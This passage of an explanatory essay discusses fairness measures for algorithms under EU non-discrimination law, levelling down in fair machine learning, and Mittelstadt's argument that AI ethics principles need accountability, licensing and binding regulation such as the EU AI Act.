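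When the researchers pushed the model towards equal treatment of men and women overall, it became fairer on the overall score, which rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but much less fair on the CDD score, which fell from 0.83 to 0.58. When they did the same for race, the overall score rose from 0.72 to 0.82 and the CDD score fell from 0.71 to 0.57. The researchers had no legal experts to consult and admit that they chose the conditioning factors arbitrarily, so the experiment cannot show which score a court should prefer.

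Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues broadly support the contextual approach, but they would like legislators to add a numerical margin. The law would presume discrimination if a developer exceeded the margin; otherwise, the claimant would have to prove it. This would give developers the certainty they want, but less of the flexibility that both Wachter and Weerts defend.

A more basic objection is that CDD may address the wrong kind of discrimination. The 2020 paper predicted that automated systems would rarely discriminate directly, but *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. It calls a narrow focus on indirect discrimination "normatively undesirable and legally flawed".

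Weerts and colleagues discuss a recruitment tool that Amazon developed but says it never used. The tool marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned a women's chess team or a women's college. The Court of Justice has held that discrimination because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy and sex are inextricably linked, and it could treat attendance at a women's college in the same way. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) stress in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that direct discrimination, unlike indirect discrimination, generally cannot be justified. If the Court did treat the practice as direct discrimination, the employer could not defend it by showing a conditional demographic disparity (CDD) of zero.

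It is hard to predict which proxies the Court would treat this way. In a case about a Danish lender that made extra identity checks on a customer born outside the EU, the Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. An auditor therefore needs to know which features a model relies on and how its results differ between groups. Counterfactuals can provide some of that evidence.

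### Measures that preserve existing bias

Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) compares decisions across groups, while many other fairness measures compare errors. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter and colleagues argued that error-based measures are hard to reconcile with EU law. They call a measure bias-preserving if it requires a model to reproduce past results with equal error rates for each group. A bias-transforming measure requires equal decision rates, so someone has to decide openly which inequalities the system may keep.

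Suppose a bank used to approve 60% of men and 30% of women. A model that copies every past decision makes no errors for either sex when measured against those decisions, so it passes a test of equal error rates. It fails a test of equal approval rates by 30 percentage points. If the old decisions were unfair, the model repeats the unfairness and still passes the first test.

The authors' real example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used in 2020 after the pandemic cancelled exams. It adjusted students' grades to match their school's earlier results. This lowered the grades of strong students at schools with weak records and disproportionately harmed poorer and ethnic minority students. Ofqual then switched to teachers' predictions. The authors accept that this corrected the technical fault, but point out that it did not address the social inequalities behind the schools'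 records.

"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" concludes that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, meaning it should help correct existing disadvantage as well as require equal treatment. A company that uses a bias-preserving measure to make decisions about people may therefore create a prima facie case of discrimination and have to justify its choice. The paper recommends bias-transforming measures instead.

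Weerts and colleagues cite this work with approval in explaining that using equal error rates as the standard means accepting the status quo. But their account of the case law weakens the legal conclusion. They find that the Court does not pursue substantive equality consistently, that formal equal treatment is enough in some contexts, and that EU law allows positive action for disadvantaged groups but does not require it. On that reading, a company may be allowed to use a bias-transforming measure but have no general duty to do so.

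The division also doesn't settle which bias-transforming metric to use. Demographic parity (equal acceptance rates) and CDD both belong to that category, yet they moved in opposite directions in Koutsoviti Koumeri's experiment. Past records are sometimes a sound guide. For example, a hospital that knows which patients had cancer has good reason to compare how often a model missed it in each group.

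### Equality by making people worse off

A developer can satisfy a chosen measure in more than one way. The university in the worked example could bring its overall disparity from 0.28 to zero by accepting 32 more women or 32 fewer men, but the second option helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argued that many fairness methods do something close to the second, and that researchers rarely notice because they report the gap between groups and not what happened to each group.

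This happens because of how these methods balance fairness against accuracy. Changing a model's lowest-confidence decisions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has such borderline cases. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means turning some rejections into acceptances in the worse-off group and some acceptances into rejections in the better-off group.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, for illustration, that the system catches 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients, and that developers can raise the rate for Black patients to 70% by flagging more borderline cases. They could then close the gap by lowering the rate for white patients to 70%. That would miss another 10 cancers for every 100 white patients who go on to develop the disease,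 without finding any more cases among Black patients.

The argument is harder to apply when places are limited. If the university can admit only 96 people, it can reach equality by accepting 48 men and 48 women, which moves 16 places from men to women. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that are unnecessary for anyone else's gain, so this would not count as levelling down.

They tested two widely used toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. Fairlearn could enforce three measures, none of them CDD. Under each one, the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost, and one of IBM's methods produced the same pattern. They had made Fairlearn's model more complex than the one in its introductory guide so that it could tell the groups apart. The test therefore shows what the software can do, not how often its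 users level down. They acknowledged that these results alone could not show whether the losses were avoidable.

The authors proposed minimum rate constraints to show that a system can be made fairer without making the better-off group worse off. Instead of requiring equal rates, a developer sets a floor for every group, such as a minimum share of cancers that the system must catch. Lowering the better-off group's rate does not help to meet that floor. On the income data, they raised women's rate of favourable decisions to the men's level without changing the men's. This reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. They also tested it on the data used to set the thresholds, so the result illustrates the principle but is a weaker guide to how the method would work for new people. The lost accuracy may mean extra scans in medicine, which are usually worth accepting, but in lending it may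 mean loans to people who cannot repay them.

The argument also limits how anyone should use CDD. Mittelstadt and colleagues still recommend conditional and unconditional parity measures as a warning that a system treats groups differently, but they object to using them as targets when choosing which model to deploy. A company that tuned its model until CDD reached zero would be ignoring their advice.

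The group released its early software as AutoGluon-Fair and later presented its own toolkit in *OxonFair* (2024). Many similar tools already existed, including Fairlearn, IBM's toolkit and an audit tool called Aequitas. Because the group built OxonFair itself, the toolkit is not evidence that other people have accepted the group's argument.

EU case law gives levelling up some support. Weerts and colleagues cite *Cresco*, in which the Court held that an employer could not fix a discriminatory holiday rule by taking the holiday away from the workers who had it, and had to extend it to the others. In *Milkova* the Court said that this duty lasts only until measures restoring equal treatment are in place, so a legislator may still be able to level down later.

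Levelling up carries its own legal risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues reach their minimum rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, and Weerts and colleagues compare such thresholds to quotas. In *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, the Court accepted flexible quotas for women but not automatic ones, and software that applies a lower threshold to every woman looks more like an automatic quota.

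## Turning ethical principles into accountable practice

A lender with good tools for explaining its decisions and testing them for discrimination may still use them only as far as the law requires. By 2019 many companies and governments had promised to do more, publishing statements that committed them to AI that is fair, transparent and respectful of human dignity. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) put the number of initiatives behind such statements at 84 or more, citing a survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. Mittelstadt accepted that the initiatives could raise awareness, but he thought most were too vague to guide anyone and that they gave policymakers a reason not to regulate.

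AI ethics statements had converged on principles close to the four used in medical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. An expert group advising the European Commission, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The resemblance made the statements more credible, because the four-principle approach, known as principlism, has had real influence in medicine. Mittelstadt argued that this influence depends on conditions that AI development lacks.

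### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors and patients broadly share a goal, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer who builds a credit model has no comparable duty to applicants. The applicant wants a loan and the company wants a profit, and Mittelstadt argues that the developer's main duty is to the company's shareholders. Employees sometimes resist, as Google employees did over a Pentagon contract. Mittelstadt thought it unacceptable for the public to depend on their consciences, especially since those who speak up often suffer for it.

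Medicine also has a long record of failures to learn from. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, and respect for patients' autonomy came later. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, helped bring about the Belmont Report of 1978. AI developers have no such shared history. They come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never meet the people their systems harm. They also lack settled norms for what principles such as "fairness" require. Two developers could both commit to fairness but choose measures that conflict, as equal acceptance rates and conditional demographic disparity (CDD) sometimes do.

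Even a clear principle needs to be turned into rules. Surgeons know what to tell a patient before an operation because hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases have produced rules on consent, so they don't have to work it out from the idea of autonomy. Developers have methods for designing with values in mind, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, without the pressure to release a product quickly. These methods bring the right people and questions into the design process, but they can't ensure that the finished system reflects a particular value. Mittelstadt added that agreement on a principle does not justify the rules somebody later derives from it, so each step needs its own defence.

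Finally, a negligent doctor may face a malpractice claim and lose their licence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, can expel a member who breaks its code, but in most countries that person can keep writing software. Mittelstadt made an exception for risks that the law already covered, such as breaches of data protection.

### His remedies, and the case for licensing

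Mittelstadt proposed five changes:

1. Organisations that publish principles should say how they will put them into effect. They need binding accountability, documentation of their models and data, and independent ethical audits. His questions for judging a statement of principles include "What happens if I fail to follow it?"
2. Companies should let researchers study the systems they actually use, so that the field can build up cases and precedents.
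3. Governments may need to license the developers of high-risk AI. They could start with systems for the public sector or with elevated risks, such as facial recognition for the police.
4. AI ethics should examine businesses and their models for making money, as well as the conduct of individual developers.
5. Everyone involved should treat ethics as a continuing process in which disagreement is normal, and stop expecting technical fixes to settle it.

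Licensing is the boldest of these proposals. Mittelstadt found it odd that society licenses doctors but not the people who build systems to replace a doctor's judgement. He knew that long-standing proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress, and he thought stronger professional accountability was unlikely in the near term.

The proposal also conflicts somewhat with his demand to look beyond individuals. If the problem is a company's business model, taking away one engineer's licence may only punish someone who had little choice. The best reply is that a licence can also protect its holder. An engineer who risks losing the right to practise has a strong reason to refuse an improper order, and the employer can't easily find a licensed replacement willing to follow it. It is hard to say whether this would work in teams spread across several countries, and Mittelstadt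 pointed out that faults in systems built this way can rarely be traced to one person.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019) presented a milder version of the argument to the public. It called for more openness from companies and quoted Mittelstadt recommending "simple changes" such as involving more ethicists and social scientists in development teams, but it did not mention licensing. In the paper, Mittelstadt had warned that embedding an ethicist costs money and that companies may discard ethical considerations that conflict with their commercial interests.

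### Whether medicine is a fair comparison

The comparison makes medicine's ethics look a little better than they are. Its professional standards did not prevent the Tuskegee syphilis study, and some philosophers think principlism muddles moral reasoning. Mittelstadt acknowledged that medicine's ethics had failed at times and that principlism had not been a complete success. He also considered the objection that hospitals have budgets to balance and that private companies develop many treatments. He answered that strict regulation stops these financial pressures from overriding patients' welfare.

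That answer suggests a better comparison than the one he chose. A company that sells a credit model is more like a drug manufacturer than a family doctor. The manufacturer never meets the patient and owes shareholders a return, and society relies mainly on testing its products rather than on its chemists' professional virtue. If AI developers are compared to drug manufacturers, their lack of a fiduciary duty matters less, and checking what they build seems more urgent than licensing them individually.

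Medical ethics also had longer to develop. More than a century passed between the first American code and the Belmont Report, while most statements of AI principles were only a few years old in 2019. Medicine's history supports Mittelstadt's claim that principles need institutions to support them. It gives less reason to think that AI principles will stay weak, since medicine's principles and institutions developed together.

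### Replies from defenders of principles

Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, agreed that it is hard to derive rules from principles. She called deriving rules the "start-point" function of principles and argued that their main value lies in a second function, "cultural influence". Principles affect what professionals notice and what their colleagues will tolerate. A designer who values inclusivity will probably approach a diagnostic system differently from one who thinks only about efficiency. Shared values can also guide people where no rule applies and make them more willing to follow existing rules. A doctor who believes in patient autonomy will check that a patient has understood the treatment, while one who believes that "doctor knows best" may just get the consent form signed.

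Seger thought that critics such as Mittelstadt tended to overlook this function. That is only partly fair, since Mittelstadt had acknowledged that principlism gave medicine a common moral language and had a place in medical training. He doubted whether AI developers form a profession that could absorb principles in the same way. He also cited a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour, and that codes worked only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. This partly answers Seger's criticism in advance. Their positions are close, because Seger wanted principles to support binding regulation and did not think they could govern AI alone.

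Luke Munn went much further than Mittelstadt, arguing that ethical guidelines for AI are useless. Björn Lundgren replied that most of Munn's criticism was unfair and misguided, and that various guidelines already included the alternatives Munn proposed. Lundgren's reply does not undermine Mittelstadt's position that principles are insufficient, since someone can reject Munn's claim entirely and still want audits and sanctions.

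### Evidence from developers and product managers

Mittelstadt's paper drew on an experiment that McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM's code and saw a short version of the code. All participants then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in each of 11 situations based on real dilemmas.

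The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid a car's true emissions during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

Mittelstadt cited the study as evidence that the code has little effect on developers' day-to-day decisions. That goes too far, because the participants answered a questionnaire about imaginary situations. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics, not whether a code works better than no ethical guidance at all.

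On the question based on the Volkswagen scandal, none of the 19 students who recognised the case said they would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggested that linking decisions to well-known cases might influence developers more than a code of ethics does, which fits Mittelstadt's call for case studies. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

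Mittelstadt was the sixth of seven authors on a later study of working conditions, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 25 American product managers, who coordinate the people building a product, about their use of generative AI. They also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries, about half of whom called themselves product managers. Earlier research had portrayed product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether ethical concerns are heard. Those interviewed saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards that senior leaders set. Some assumed that another team had already checked the ethics, and one said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

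In the survey, 77% said it was unclear what counted as responsible use. About 80% had taken at least one responsible step, but usually an easy one. Some 47% had considered or protected data privacy, while 25% had audited a tool and only 14% had tested one by trying to make it go wrong.

People whose organisations had principles for responsible AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices in the survey, with odds ratios from 1.83 for protecting privacy to 7.06 for taking ethics training. The odds ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 for leadership commitment, and from 2.20 (audits) to 14.44 (adversarial testing) for a policy on generative AI. Clear incentives were significantly associated with more resource-intensive practices, such as audits and bias testing, but not with protecting privacy or documenting data and models.

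Smith and colleagues describe these odds ratios as how many "times" more likely a practice becomes, which exaggerates the difference. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 20% of people without principles took the training, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 7.06 gives odds of about 1.77, or 64% of people, roughly three times as many rather than seven.

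The survey can't show that principles caused any of this. A company may publish principles and run audits because it is already careful, and each respondent described both their employer and their own conduct. Even so, the results are more favourable to principles than the 2019 paper was. They support Seger's view that principles can do some good inside an organisation, and Mittelstadt's view that expensive safeguards need backing from above.

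### Who took up the argument

Researchers who design audits found Mittelstadt's paper useful. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites it on the lack of proven methods for putting principles into practice, then proposes a method. A company's own auditors would treat its declared principles as goals and check, before a system's release, how it might fail to meet them. This uses his criticism constructively, but he had asked for independent audits, and internal auditors answer to the company.

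Its influence on official policy is harder to establish. The closest match to its argument is a feasibility study of a legal framework for AI, prepared in December 2020 for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The study reports that guidelines agree on general principles but disagree sharply about practice, and that voluntary rules cannot replace mandatory ones, partly because developers and the people they affect may have different interests. Mittelstadt had made all these points, but the study draws them from a review of 116 documents by Ienca and Vayena, two of the three researchers whose survey had supplied his figure of 84. The resemblance may therefore come from work that both used.

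The Council of Europe did seek Mittelstadt's advice on another subject, AI and the doctor-patient relationship. Its brochure (Council of Europe, 2023) lists a report on the topic that one of its steering committees commissioned from him as a consultant. The commission shows that officials valued his expertise in medical ethics, but not that they accepted, or had even considered, his argument about principles.

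### Binding duties since 2019

The law has since moved towards some of his remedies. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Authorities can fine companies that don't comply. The Act places these duties on organisations, as Mittelstadt wanted, but most of these companies will assess their own compliance. It also treats AI more like a product than a profession, since it neither licenses developers nor gives them a fiduciary duty to the people their systems are used to evaluate.

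The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, someone refused a loan in the EU must rely mainly on older law, including the GDPR's right to an explanation.

A 2026 Illinois law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models, starting in 2028. It is the first state law in the US to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits come closer to the outside scrutiny Mittelstadt asked for than the EU's self-assessment does, but they would not cover a bank that builds its own credit model.

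Neither law is evidence of his influence. Other critics were already complaining in 2018 and 2019 that companies were using ethics to delay regulation, and he cited several of them.

In October 2026 the University of Oxford published *AI's existential crisis*, a comment by Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) on AI companies' warnings that their own technology poses existential risks. According to its published summary, they argue that the public "funds and fuels" this technology and should demand more in return than promises of economic growth.
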